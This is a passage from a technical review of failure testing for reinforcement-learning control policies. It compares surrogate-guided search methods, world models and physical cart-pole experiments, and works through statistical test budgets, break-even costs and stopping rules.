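| No imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
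| Episode stopped halfway | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| One imagined episode per test case | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Plain average instead of weighting | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.155 |

Every change lowered the score significantly, except removing the imagined episode on the Humanoid. The Humanoid's starting pose and speeds largely determine whether it falls, so the test case alone contains most of the information the surrogate needs. On DonkeyCar, the outcome depends on how the policy handles successive bends, and removing the imagined episode cut the score by more than half.

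On the Humanoid, imagining half an episode gave worse results than imagining none of it. One likely reason is that the model was trained to predict failure only from the last step of each logged episode, so it had no labeled examples of states from the middle of an episode.

The imagined episodes are not very accurate. After 30 steps, the error in the predicted path was 0.48 on the Humanoid and 0.55 on DonkeyCar, in standardised units. Predicting the average path in the log gives errors of 0.53 and 0.60. The imagined car also sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed. This lowers all the scores but affects their order less, and DREAMTEST uses only the order.

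### Outdated labels

A training log records whether the policy failed at that point in training, but the final policy may pass a test case that an earlier version failed, or fail one that an earlier version passed. The earlier studies measured the accuracy of their surrogates against the logged outcomes. Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged test cases with the final policy, and the outcome changed in 2 percent of them for Parking, 8 percent for Humanoid and 10 percent for DonkeyCar.

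Those percentages make the problem look smaller than it is, because most test cases pass both times. Among the failures, the disagreement is large. The shares below are calculated from the reported failure rates and numbers of changed outcomes:

| Task | Logged failures that passed when rerun | Failures of the final policy that the log records as passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 60% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 59% | 57% |
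| DonkeyCar | 38% | 44% |

Biagiola and Tonella point out that policies take deliberately random actions during training, which can cause a failure by themselves. They also treat the Humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators as non-deterministic, so some outcomes would change even if the same policy ran twice. Xu and colleagues reran each test case only once, so they cannot separate these causes from the effect of learning.

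The bad labels affected the surrogates less than one might expect. When fresh outcomes replaced the logged ones, DREAMTEST's ranking score hardly changed on the Humanoid and rose on DonkeyCar. In Parking it fell from 0.156 to 0.120, but the failure rate nearly halved, so the ranking improved relative to a random order. The network seems to learn which regions are dangerous even though many individual labels are wrong.

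### Searches that return known failures

Indago's searches can start from failures in the log and can return the same test case unchanged. Its genetic search keeps the best candidates from one generation to the next, so it returns the original if no altered version has a higher predicted probability of failure. Running that test case then only confirms a failure that was already in the log.

Rerunning the log needs no surrogate, and in Parking it found more failures than either of Indago's searches (31, compared with 13 and 27). Biagiola and Tonella, who reported this comparison, found that the reruns and the searches mostly led to different groups of failures. But they did not subtract exact repeats from their main counts, so it is unclear how many of the 42 DonkeyCar failures were new.

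Xu and colleagues count a failure as new only if the test case differs from every logged failure after rounding to four decimal places, so rerunning the log finds no new failures. Even so, moving one of the Humanoid's joints by 0.0001 is enough to make a failure "new", so they also grouped the failures by the policy's behaviour, using every number of clusters from 2 to 40. With ranking, DREAMTEST covered the most clusters in Parking and on the Humanoid at almost every cluster count. On DonkeyCar, several other surrogates covered more when the clusters were few and broad.

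On DonkeyCar, repeated failures greatly inflated DREAMTEST's count when it used genetic search. It produced 36.8 failures in 50 runs, its highest count anywhere, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of logged failures. The other 3.8 were new and fell into an average of 1.1 clusters. With ranking, the same surrogate found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters.

With the same genetic search, two less accurate surrogates found more new failures than DREAMTEST (5.5 and 6.7). Xu and colleagues suggest that DREAMTEST identifies the dangerous region around a known failure so precisely that the search stays there, while a noisier surrogate lets it move away. This explanation is plausible, but neither difference is statistically significant. With single copies of the surrogates instead of averages of ten, DREAMTEST found more new failures (5.6) than either of the other two (0.4 and 5.1). There is much stronger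 evidence that genetic search was the wrong choice for DREAMTEST on this task (p = 0.001) than that DREAMTEST's accuracy caused the poor result.

### Do world models reproduce failures?

DREAMTEST's imagined episodes only need to be accurate enough to rank test cases usefully. Other researchers want to replace the simulator with world models and judge a policy by what happens in the generated episodes. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven such models reproduce the failures of robot arms and a humanoid robot that handle objects. The models generate what the robot would see, and the real policy reacts to it, whereas DREAMTEST also imitates the policy.

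One study ran five policies on 20 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator and compared their failures with those in episodes generated by learned models. It also repeated the simulator runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Across policies, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, compared with 0.94 for the repeated runs. But the models gave almost no information about the stage at which each policy fails, with correlations from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the repeated runs. In one sorting task, 66 percent of a policy's simulator episodes failed when the robot tried to grasp a small block. In one model's generated episodes, the figure was 6 percent, and the robot failed mostly when placing the block.

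Zhang and colleagues also looked for cases where a small change makes a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which the real success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured those rates again with new random events. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100 percent to zero. Only two of the seven models predicted any decline, and both predicted a 20-point drop. Across all pairs, the models understated the difference in 95.2 percent of comparisons.

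That percentage exaggerates the models' tendency to smooth over sudden changes. The researchers chose the pairs because the real difference was large, so even a model whose errors went equally in both directions would usually predict a smaller difference. A fairer test is whether a model correctly predicted which of the two scenes was worse. The best results were 69 percent for changes of position, 59 percent for orientation and 76 percent for size, compared with 95 to 100 percent for the repeated simulator runs.

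WorldFailBench did not include DREAMTEST, and its models and tasks differ considerably from DREAMTEST's. If a tester judges a policy by generated episodes alone, a missed boundary makes an unsafe policy look safe. DREAMTEST confirms every reported failure with a real run, so a wrong prediction instead wastes a run or leaves a failure undiscovered. An undiscovered failure is harder to notice than a wasted run, and hill climbing is especially likely to miss failures because it relies on the surrogate to show how small changes affect the outcome.

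### Failures that are not in the log

Uesato and colleagues warned that their method can miss a kind of failure that the weaker policies never had. Late in training, for example, a robot that finds a faster way of walking may start to trip in poses from which earlier, slower policies recovered. The log then contains many successful runs from those poses, so a surrogate trained on it predicts that they are safe.

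Such failures may be common. More than half of the Humanoid failures that Xu and colleagues found by rerunning the log had been logged as passes. Some of these probably lie close to logged failures, where the surrogate already predicts failure, and others are due to chance. Xu and colleagues did not break the results down to show how many lie in regions that the surrogate predicts are safe.

In Lin and colleagues' maps of cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, block-shaped failures recurred across training algorithms. Earlier versions of one policy should therefore share them too, so a log of those versions' runs may help predict them. There is less reason to expect the log to contain the isolated, point-shaped failures. None of the studies of surrogates trained on logs used these three tasks, although a computer could run enough cart-pole episodes to find almost all of a policy's failures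 and check which ones a surrogate misses.

A log may also contain too few failures of any kind. Biagiola and Tonella simplified the training of their policies until only 17 usable failures remained in Parking and 13 on DonkeyCar. They then trained the surrogate to predict how close an episode came to failing, measured, for example, by how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Starting from random test cases, this version found 3 failures in Parking, 12 on the Humanoid and 10 on DonkeyCar, while rerunning the logged failures found 1, 1 and 2 respectively. A surrogate can therefore learn from near misses when failures are scarce, if the tester can measure the distance to a failure and the policy came close to failing during training.

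If the surrogate selects every real run, it can keep missing the same failures even when the tester adds more runs. Suppose 1 percent of test cases lie in a region where the final policy always fails but its predecessors always passed. Fifty random runs have a 39 percent chance of hitting that region. A surrogate that rates the region as safe will choose 50 other test cases from its pool of 3,000, and would also miss the region with 500 runs if enough other cases scored higher. ARIsTEO refits its surrogate after each wrong prediction, but Indago and DREAMTEST train theirs once and do not update it with results from the validation runs. Even refitting mainly corrects false alarms, since the surrogate gets new data only from the places it selected. Adding some random runs gives the tester a chance to find failures in regions the surrogate rates as safe.

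## Evidence from physical rigs

In most of the experiments so far, the "real" run that checked a predicted failure was itself a simulation. Such a run can reveal errors in the surrogate, but finding errors in the simulator requires a physical run. Cart-pole is convenient for physical tests because the rig fits on a laboratory bench.

### What the simulated cart leaves out

In Gymnasium's cart-pole, a push acts as soon as the policy chooses it, and there is no friction. The rig in *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) is made of standard industrial parts. Each command passes through a control computer, a data network, a programmable controller and a motor controller, and about 100 milliseconds, or five steps of the simulated task, pass before the sensors register any effect. In the episode with steady pushes to the right, a switch to pushing left had to take effect after at most six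 pushes. With a five-step delay, the policy would have to order the switch after the first push, while the pole still leaned 2.9 degrees to the right.

The neural network does not have to add much to such a delay. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) ran 40 small control networks on a microcontroller, and no decision took more than 0.26 milliseconds.

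Motors also have limits that the simulated push lacks. The simulated cart gets 10 newtons at any speed, but an electric motor pushes less hard the faster it turns, because its rotation generates a voltage that opposes the supply. The values that Xu and Tran give for their laboratory cart, whose motor takes at most 10 volts, imply a forward force at speed $v$ of about

$$F = 17.2 - 7.7\,v - 5.4\,v \text{ newtons},$$

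leaving out the pull of the pendulum. The 7.7 is the motor's own loss and the 5.4 is friction. This cart has 17 newtons available at a standstill, 4 newtons at 1 m/s and none at 1.3 m/s. In the simulated episode, the cart reached 2.1 m/s.

In simulation, an episode ends when the cart crosses a line, but a real cart can hit something. Lange and colleagues' rig has a switch at the left end of the track and a software limit at the right. They also penalized the policy when the cart was in the areas just before either end, to reduce strain on the hardware.

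Starting conditions are also harder to set up on a rig. A simulator can begin with the pole already rotating, but a physical pole has to be set in motion first. When Lange and colleagues wanted to start a controller with the pole swinging fast, they had another policy swing it up and balance it for four seconds, then switched controllers. Testers may therefore struggle to reproduce a simulated failure that depends on an exact combination of position, lean and speeds.

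### NFQ2.0 on an industrial rig

Neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ), a learning algorithm from 2005, estimates the future cost of each action by repeatedly training a neural network on all the steps recorded so far. NFQ2.0 keeps the algorithm but uses a larger network and newer training methods. The task is harder than the standard cart-pole task because the pole starts hanging down and the policy has to swing it up before balancing it. Twenty times a second, the policy sends the cart a command to move left, move right or stop. Lange and colleagues used a simulator for preliminary tests but ran all the evaluations they report on the physical rig.

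To cope with the delay, the network receives the last six states and actions instead of just the current state. With only the current state, the best policy swung the pole up but could not keep it upright. The last two states and actions were enough to fix this.

The researchers trained the controller from scratch five times, with 500 episodes of up to 20 seconds in each run. After every training episode, they ran one evaluation episode without random exploration. Each run took about 16 hours, including five and a half hours of operating the cart. The runs had similar results, each finding its best policy after 74 to 108 episodes. These policies kept the pole within 1.25 to 1.69 degrees of vertical on average.

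That makes about 2,500 evaluation episodes on hardware, but they can't be pooled into one failure rate because the policy changed after each training episode. The researchers therefore chose five promising policies from one training run and tested each five more times, for up to four minutes at a time. The policy from episode 105 had looked fine in its single evaluation but dropped the pole in several of the longer runs. It had balanced the pole for a while first, so even repeated 20-second tests could easily have missed the problem.

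The starting conditions also changed during the experiment. Each episode began where the previous one had left the cart, with the pole still swinging. As the data grew, the network took longer to update, and the pole lost more of its swing before the next evaluation. By about episode 200 it was nearly at rest, which makes the swing-up harder. Lange and colleagues attribute a slight decline in the scores between episodes 120 and 200 to this change. The confidence bounds for random testing require independent draws from one distribution, and these evaluations did not meet that requirement.

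After about 200 episodes the policies themselves got worse in all five runs, and most of them dropped the pole, let it lean too far or drifted from the centre. In a few evaluations the policy did much worse than in the rest, hitting an end stop or never getting the pole up. Most of these evaluations had started very close to an end stop. The same policies did about as well as their neighbours from several random starts, so Lange and colleagues blamed the bad results on unlucky starting positions. These failures are still worth finding in a test, because a cart at rest beside an end stop can usually move away from it, so most of them were probably avoidable.

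### A controller trained on the wrong equations

Xu and Tran trained two controllers in simulation with the same network design and learning algorithm. One learned on a detailed model of their laboratory cart, and the other on a linear model that leaves out friction and motor inertia and is accurate only near the upright position. Both controllers balanced the pendulum in simulation. The one trained on the linear model even balanced it when tested on the detailed model, although the cart moved slightly beyond its 0.2-metre limit.

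They then recorded five runs of each controller on the real cart. The controller from the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. It recovered more slowly from taps in one direction than in the other, although the physics is symmetrical. The controller from the linear model did much worse, with nobody touching the pendulum:

| Run | Result on the real cart |
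|---|---|
| 1 | Pendulum fell within 5 seconds |
| 2 | Cart left the track after about 4 seconds |
| 3 and 4 | Balanced for over 40 seconds, shaking constantly |
| 5 | Looked stable for 15 seconds, then drifted off the track at almost 30 |

With the 10-second limit of CartPole-v1, run 5 would have counted as a pass.

Xu and Tran suspect that the missing friction explains the difference between the controllers. In simulation, changing the cart's friction affected the linear-trained controller more than most other changes did. The force equation above makes this plausible, since removing the friction term cuts the cart's resistance to motion by 41 percent. But the two models differ in several ways, and the researchers did not train a controller with only the friction restored. They also trained only one controller per model, so some of the difference may come from luck in training.

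### A guarantee about simulated runs

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tried to establish before deployment that a policy is safe enough for hardware. Their method builds the statistical check into training:

1. Use a linear model to calculate a region of starting states from which a simple controller provably stays within its limits.
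2. Train a neural network on sample starts from this region. The training makes random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that give better runs.
3. Test the network on new random starts in the simulator. If any run fails, add that start to the training set and return to step 2.
4. If none fails, enlarge the region in one direction and repeat. Stop when no direction can be enlarged further.

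The procedure produces a policy and a region of starting states. With 99 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of simulated runs from that region break a safety limit or score below a stated reward. Curcio and colleagues do not report how many runs a check took, but the zero-failure formula requires at least 459. Each check has up to a 1 percent chance of passing a policy that is not good enough. If the procedure retrains and checks many times, that chance accumulates unless the method corrects for it.

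The final region was 6.14 times as large as the calculated one for cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The ratios differ because cart-pole has 4 state values and the quadrotor has 12. In both cases, the region became about 57 percent wider per dimension on average.

The guarantee depends on the simulator's equations, the time limit and how starting states and disturbances are sampled. For the more robust version of the policy, the simulator changed each sensor reading by a random percentage, typically about 5 percent, and added a little noise to each action. A percentage error disappears when the reading is zero, so the simulated sensors are almost perfect when the pole is upright and the cart is centred. The guarantee does not cover a delay or a sensor that always reads half a degree too high. The same group's check first appeared in Curcio, Mancini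 and Tronci (2026), *SMC-ES*, which claims that its simulated Humanoid never falls from any starting state, but the theorem supports only the claim that falls are rarer than a chosen limit.

On a physical cart-pole, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo tested three controllers from three starting distances, with and without a large fan blowing. The policy trained with noise settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds in every condition. The policy trained without noise took 14 to 20 seconds, as did the simple linear controller in most conditions. But from the furthest start, the linear controller settled in 2.4 seconds with the fan on and 19 with it off, so chance probably has a large effect on these times. The paper gives one set of results per condition, without the number of runs behind each.

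The researchers tested only verified policies and the linear controller on hardware. Four policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had failed the check, breaking a limit in 2.6 to 13.7 percent of cart-pole runs from the smaller region. Without hardware tests of those four, the experiment cannot show whether the check separates policies that work on hardware from those that don't.

One comparison suggests that passing the check for the small initial region is not enough. The first policy trained without noise passed it but failed to stabilise the cart-pole, apparently on the physical rig, while the final version succeeded. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer, but the final policy had also trained for longer and on harder starts, which could explain its success equally well.

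### False alarms and missed failures

A simulated test can be wrong in two ways. It may report a failure that would not happen on hardware, or pass a start from which the real system fails. Let $a$ be the share of starts that fail only in the simulator and $b$ the share that fail only on hardware. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{sim}} - a + b.$$

Suppose 1 percent of simulated runs fail, $a$ is 0.6 percent and $b$ is 2 percent. The real failure rate is then 1 − 0.6 + 2 = 2.4 percent. The estimate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 simulated runs and 0.01 with a million. Both estimates still centre on 1 percent, because $a$ and $b$ depend on the simulator's equations, not on the number of runs. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the estimated failure rate is right but the list of failing starts is still wrong, and further runs add false alarms to the list but none of the missing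 failures.

Xu and Tran's simulations show how large such errors can be between two models of one cart. They ran the linear-trained controller from 80,979 starts on both models. It succeeded from 26,583 of them on the linear model and from 16,318 on the detailed one. So at least 10,265 starts passed on the linear model and failed on the detailed one, and repeating them on the linear model would never have revealed it. (The totals are not failure rates, since the researchers looked for new starts near earlier successes.)

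Testers can vary the friction, delay or mass in the simulator to reveal some failures that would otherwise not appear in simulation, but this works only for simulator errors they have thought of.

A flawed simulator could still help choose between policies if it ranked them correctly. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, compared simulated and real rankings of walking policies for a humanoid robot. With 13 policies stepping in place, the rank correlation was below 0.25, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Simulated attacks designed to unbalance the robot did not predict the real order any better. With five policies on uneven, slippery ground, the correlation was 1 for a general performance score and −0.3 for a score based only on stability. Five policies is a very small sample, and all the policies came from late in training, when they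 may differ little. Still, the stability result is discouraging because that score is the most relevant to safety testing.

### What a few real runs can establish

A few real runs can be enough to reject a controller, however many simulated runs have succeeded. Xu and Tran's linear-trained controller failed three of its five real runs. If those runs were independent, its failure rate is at least 19 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

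Five clean runs are much weaker evidence in a controller's favour, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. The failure counts alone also don't show conclusively that the linear-trained controller is worse. If both controllers were equally likely to fail, all three failures would occur with the linear-trained one about 8 percent of the time. The constant shaking in its two successful runs is further evidence against it.

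Measurements such as the pole's average lean can distinguish policies in fewer tests than counts of failures can. Lange and colleagues ran five longer tests of each policy. The average lean was 1.68 degrees for one policy and 1.24 degrees for another, and each varied by less than 0.1 degrees between tests. Five tests were enough to show which policy held the pole more steadily, but not how often either would drop it.

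False alarms are also fairly easy to detect. A tester can pick ten simulated failures at random and repeat them on the rig. If the real system passes all ten, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at most 26 percent of the simulated failures also occur on hardware. Missed failures take far more work to detect because they are among the starts that passed in simulation. If 1 percent of those starts fail on hardware, the tester needs 299 runs on the rig, or about five hours at a minute each, for a 95 percent chance of finding even one failure.

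Real runs can also improve the simulator. Lange and colleagues measured their rig's delay by commanding abrupt changes in motor speed and noting when the sensors responded, which requires no trained policy. A tester can add the measured delay to the simulator and repeat the earlier test cases, including the ones that passed.

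## Choosing a test budget

A tester with a simulator and a deadline has to decide how many runs to buy and which starting conditions to spend them on. Most of this can be settled before the main tests begin:

1. State the aim (one failure, many different failures or a failure rate) and the highest failure rate that would be acceptable for a stated distribution of starts.
2. Time a few dozen runs, including resets and any computing between runs.
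3. Run a random pilot to get a rough failure rate.
4. Use that rate to work out whether a guided method would pay for itself.
5. Set aside validation runs for predicted failures, and random runs for a final test.
6. Write down when testing will stop.

The pilot can be short, because ten failures are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 30 percent, which is precise enough to choose a method. If a tenth of the budget produces no failures, the tester still has an upper bound on the rate and can end the pilot.

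### When guidance pays

Suppose a run costs $c$ and a share $p$ of random runs fail. Random testing then costs $c/p$ per failure. A guided method adds an overhead $g$ to each run and raises the share of failing runs to $q$, so it costs $(c+g)/q$ per failure. It is cheaper if

$$\frac{c+g}{q} < \frac{c}{p}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad g < c\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right).$$

If the method also has a one-time cost $T$, such as training a surrogate, and the tester spreads it over $n$ runs, the condition becomes

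$$g+\frac{T}{n} < c\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right).$$

Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, the pilot alone can rule some methods out. If a policy fails a third of the time, the overhead $g$ can be at most $2c$, however good the guidance is. At a failure rate of 0.23 percent, it can be over $400c$. The tester doesn't know $q$ in advance, but can calculate the value it has to exceed, $p(1+g/c)$, and run a small guided trial to check whether it does.

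On hardware, a failure may also cause damage. If the damage costs the same each time, it raises the cost per failure equally for both methods and doesn't change which is cheaper per failure. It still limits how many failures the tester can afford to find.

The formula counts every failure, including near-duplicates. A tester who wants different failures should let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of runs that reveal a new kind of failure, which fall as testing goes on. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, studied this for ordinary software. They divided a program's inputs into groups so that the inputs in each group either all trigger the same error or all work correctly. Random testing often returns to a group it has already tried, while their idealised systematic method tries a new group every time but takes longer per test.

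In one of Böhme and Paul's examples, there are 1,000 equal groups, 15 of them contain errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, random testing has found about 8 errors and the systematic method 6. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units, and the systematic method is ahead from then on. Böhme and Paul therefore propose starting with random tests and switching when the systematic method is expected to find more errors per unit of time. In their simulations, this did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both. Unlike their ideal systematic method, a real guided method repeats itself, so it would need a lower overhead to overtake random testing at the same point.

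### Break-even points for STARLA and DREAMTEST

The papers on STARLA and DREAMTEST do not give break-even points, but their published figures are enough to calculate them.

STARLA's cart-pole search took Zolfagharian and colleagues 89 minutes for 5,441 episodes. If all 89 minutes are overhead, $g$ is 0.98 seconds per episode. STARLA's 32 percent lead over random testing makes $q/p$ 1.32. Guidance pays if

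$$c > \frac{0.98}{0.32} \approx 3 \text{ seconds}.$$

Some of the 89 minutes was probably spent running episodes, but all 5,441 would take under three minutes at the 31 milliseconds per run that Lin and colleagues measured. At that speed, random testing could run about 170,000 episodes in 89 minutes and find about 57,000 failures.

The same calculation for Mountain Car, where a search took 65 minutes, gives a break-even point of about 7 seconds per run. Even when runs are very slow, STARLA can't reduce testing time on cart-pole by more than $1-p/q$, or 24 percent. These figures include failures that depend on replaced observations. If those failures are excluded, STARLA would not save time no matter how long each run took.

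For Parking, Xu and colleagues found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 runs with DREAMTEST and hill climbing, compared with 0.5 for random testing. This makes $q/p$ 29. Training the ten surrogates one after another takes 200 minutes, or 240 seconds for each of the 50 runs. The search took 30 to 60 minutes, and 45 minutes adds another 54 seconds per run. The break-even point is then

$$c = \frac{240+54}{28} \approx 10 \text{ seconds}.$$

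The random result is based on about five failures in 500 runs. With the 1.4 percent failure rate from rerunning the training log, the break-even point rises to 15 seconds. It falls to 4 seconds with a single surrogate, which found 10.2 failures and takes 20 minutes to train. The break-even point is about 2 seconds if the ten surrogates already exist from an earlier search on the same policy.

A tester who wants only one failure has fewer runs over which to spread the training time. If 1.4 percent of random runs fail, half of all random searches would find a failure within 49 runs. DREAMTEST needed a median of 1.5 to 12.5 runs, depending on the task and search method, so it saves at most about 48 runs. Two hundred minutes of training therefore saves time overall only if each run takes more than four minutes.

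### Stopping rules

It takes 299 random runs without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a policy fails at most 1 percent of the time. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 299 clean runs in a row from almost any policy. A policy that fails 2 percent of the time would need about 21,000 runs on average, which take 11 minutes on cart-pole at 31 milliseconds per run. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, explains that, in general, deciding when to stop by looking at the results produces too many false positives unless the test corrects for it.

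The tester can allow for a few failures, provided the number is fixed beforehand. Each of these plans gives a policy with a 1 percent failure rate at most a 5 percent chance of passing. They differ in how they treat a better policy, such as the cart-pole policy that failed in 0.23 percent of runs:

| Random runs | Failures allowed | Chance that the 0.23% policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 51% |
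| 473 | 1 | 71% |
| 628 | 2 | 83% |

This policy would fail the 299-run test about half the time, although its failure rate is less than a quarter of the limit. If more runs are practical, a longer test that allows two failures is usually better. The tester can stop once the failures exceed the allowed number, because the policy has already failed the test.

To compare two policies, testers can use statistical tests that allow early stopping. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) notes that hardware comparisons often have only 10 to 60 trials per setting. Its method, STEP, lets the tester stop at any point up to a maximum set in advance, and needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier methods of this kind. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), early stopping saved about 500 to 700 of 2,000 planned simulator runs.

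A search for failures doesn't support a claim about the failure rate, but it also needs a stopping rule. The simplest is a fixed amount of time. If the runs are random, the tester can also judge how much is left to find by grouping the failures into kinds and estimating the chance that the next run reveals a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. With four such kinds in 2,000 runs, the estimate is 0.2 percent.

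### One hour with a fast cart-pole simulator

Suppose a compiled cart-pole simulator takes 1 millisecond per episode, and the tester has an hour on one processor core. The acceptable failure rate is one in 100,000, and the policy actually fails in 0.23 percent of runs.

| Use | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random pilot | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| Random search for failures | 1,790,000 | 30 minutes |
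| Final random test | 1,800,000 | 30 minutes |

The pilot produces about 23 failures within ten seconds, enough to show that the policy is unacceptable. It also shows that STARLA is too slow to be useful here. Even if every guided run failed, STARLA would find failures faster than random search only if its overhead were below 0.44 seconds per run, and its overhead is 0.98 seconds. A fuzzer that raised the share of failing runs to 5 percent could add up to 21 milliseconds per run before it became slower than random search, so it might be worth trying. But random search finds about 4,000 failures in half an hour, and it has a 95 percent chance of hitting any given failure region that covers at least one in 600,000 starts. Running a second policy from each failing start, to check that the failure was avoidable, takes another four seconds.

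The developer then repairs the policy, and the final test uses new random starts. If at most 10 of the 1.8 million runs fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in the simulator is no higher than one in 100,000. The tester can't reuse the search runs for this because they tested the old policy. The search may also have drawn its starts from a wider range than the controller will meet in use.

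### One day at 30 seconds a run

Now suppose a run takes 30 seconds and the tester has 24 hours on one computer, enough for 2,880 runs if nothing else uses the time. The acceptable failure rate is 1 percent. The policy comes with a training log, and the policy's failure rate and the surrogate's performance match those for Parking.

A surrogate saves time when runs are this long. Hill climbing finds the most failures per run, but once the surrogates are built, using them to rank candidates takes less time per new failure if a run lasts less than about 44 seconds. DREAMTEST can score 3,000 random candidates in half a minute, and 6.6 of the 50 it ranked highest were new failures. That comes to 232 seconds per new failure, compared with 290 for hill climbing. Ranking also scales better, because the tester can draw a larger pool and still run only the top 1.7 percent, whereas hill climbing keeps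 returning to the failures in the log.

| Use | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random pilot | 100 | 0.8 |
| Training ten surrogates | none | 3.3 |
| Validation runs chosen by ranking | 1,000 | 8.5 |
| Random runs during the search | 200 | 1.7 |
| Rerunning failures | 500 | 4.2 |
| Final random test | 628 | 5.2 |

The total is 23.7 hours, excluding policy repair. The ranked runs should find about 132 failures if the surrogate does as well as it did in Parking. In the time that training and ranking take, random testing could do 1,420 runs and find about 20 failures. So the surrogate could do much worse than expected and still be worthwhile, as long as more than 2 percent of its selected runs fail.

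The budget includes 200 random runs because a surrogate can miss a whole failure region. These runs have an 87 percent chance of hitting a region that covers 1 percent of starts at least once. The 500 reruns are enough to rerun each failure more than three times, including once with a second policy, once with the repaired policy and at least once as a repeat. The final test allows up to two failures.

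Each run of the satellite model takes 84 minutes, so the final test alone would take 37 days. The tester would then have to accept a weaker claim. Fifty-nine runs without a failure would take three and a half days and support an upper limit of 5 percent on the failure rate.

### Retraining, training seeds and random environments

After retraining a policy, the tester should rerun the old failures to see whether the repair worked, and also run fresh random cases. When Kang and colleagues retrained their BipedalWalker policy on MDPFuzz's failures, they fixed 12 of 1,000 random cases and broke 9. If retraining had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about two thirds of the time, so 1,000 cases were too few to show an improvement of this size.

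Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad policy will pass. Suppose a developer trains five policies that differ only in their random seed, tests each one at 95 percent confidence and uses any that passes. If all five are unacceptable, there is up to a 23 percent chance that at least one passes. Testing each at 99 percent confidence keeps that chance below 5 percent, but raises the number of clean runs required from 299 to 459 per policy. The same applies when a developer repairs and retests one policy several times.

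Judging a training method requires several seeds. Suppose the failure rate averages 1 percent across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. After 400 runs of one policy, the sampling error is also about 0.5 points. From then on, the tester learns more about the method by training and testing another policy than by running the same one again, unless training takes a lot of time or compute.

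In a random environment, the same start can pass on one run and fail on the next. A new start gives more information about the overall failure rate than a repeat does, so the best way to estimate that rate is to run each start once, with new random events each time. Repeats show how often a particular start fails. Biagiola and Tonella's rule counts a start as a failure only if more than half of ten runs fail. A start that fails one time in five has less than a 1 percent chance of being counted under this rule, though a developer would probably want to know about it. Testing each start once and repeating only those that fail takes fewer runs than repeating every start. The failure rate for each repeated start is then calculated from the repeats alone, because the tester selected the original run for having failed.

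### Combining cheap and accurate simulators

Sometimes a tester has both a quick, rough simulator and a slow, accurate one. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, built a search that chooses between simulators before every run. It predicts the margin of safety $\rho$ and assumes that for a test case $e$ the two simulators are related by

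$$\rho_{\text{accurate}}(e) = \eta\,\rho_{\text{cheap}}(e) + \text{gap}(e).$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant, and the gap is a function that the search learns from runs on both. For each possible test case and simulator, the search estimates how much a run would reduce its uncertainty about where the worst case lies. It divides this estimate by how much of the test budget the run would use, then picks the test case and simulator with the highest ratio.

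On cart-pole, a run in the accurate simulator took about 21 times as much compute as a run in the low-accuracy one, and the search used the low-accuracy simulator for 77 percent of its runs. The average run therefore took 73 percent less compute than an accurate one. But the compute used per real failure fell by only 32 percent in one version of the search and 50 percent in another that added a third simulator of medium accuracy, and the paper is inconsistent about which version saved more. Many failures found in the low-accuracy simulator did not occur in the accurate one, and a search that used only the accurate simulator found more real failures in the same number of runs.

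Shahrooei and colleagues calculated the budget figures in this comparison by multiplying the ratio of running times by the similarity of the simulated paths, so a fast simulator counts as a smaller saving if it behaves very differently. Their two cart-pole simulators are an artificial pair. The "low-fidelity" one is the standard task with a 10-newton push and a noisy position sensor, while the "high-fidelity" one pushes with 20 newtons. An engineer would normally get the force right in both, so the savings could be quite different with a realistic pair.

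*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) uses a similar rule to choose simulators for training a policy. On a simulated running robot, the rule did better than always using the cheapest or the most accurate simulator. With a large budget, dividing it equally between simulators worked almost as well, so careful selection mattered most when the budget was small.

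To estimate a failure rate, the tester can run many cases on the cheap simulator and correct the result with a few cases run on both. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with simulated and physical robot trials. If $f$ is 1 for a failure in the cheap simulator and $Y$ is 1 for a failure in the accurate simulator or on hardware, the simplest form of the estimate is

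$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

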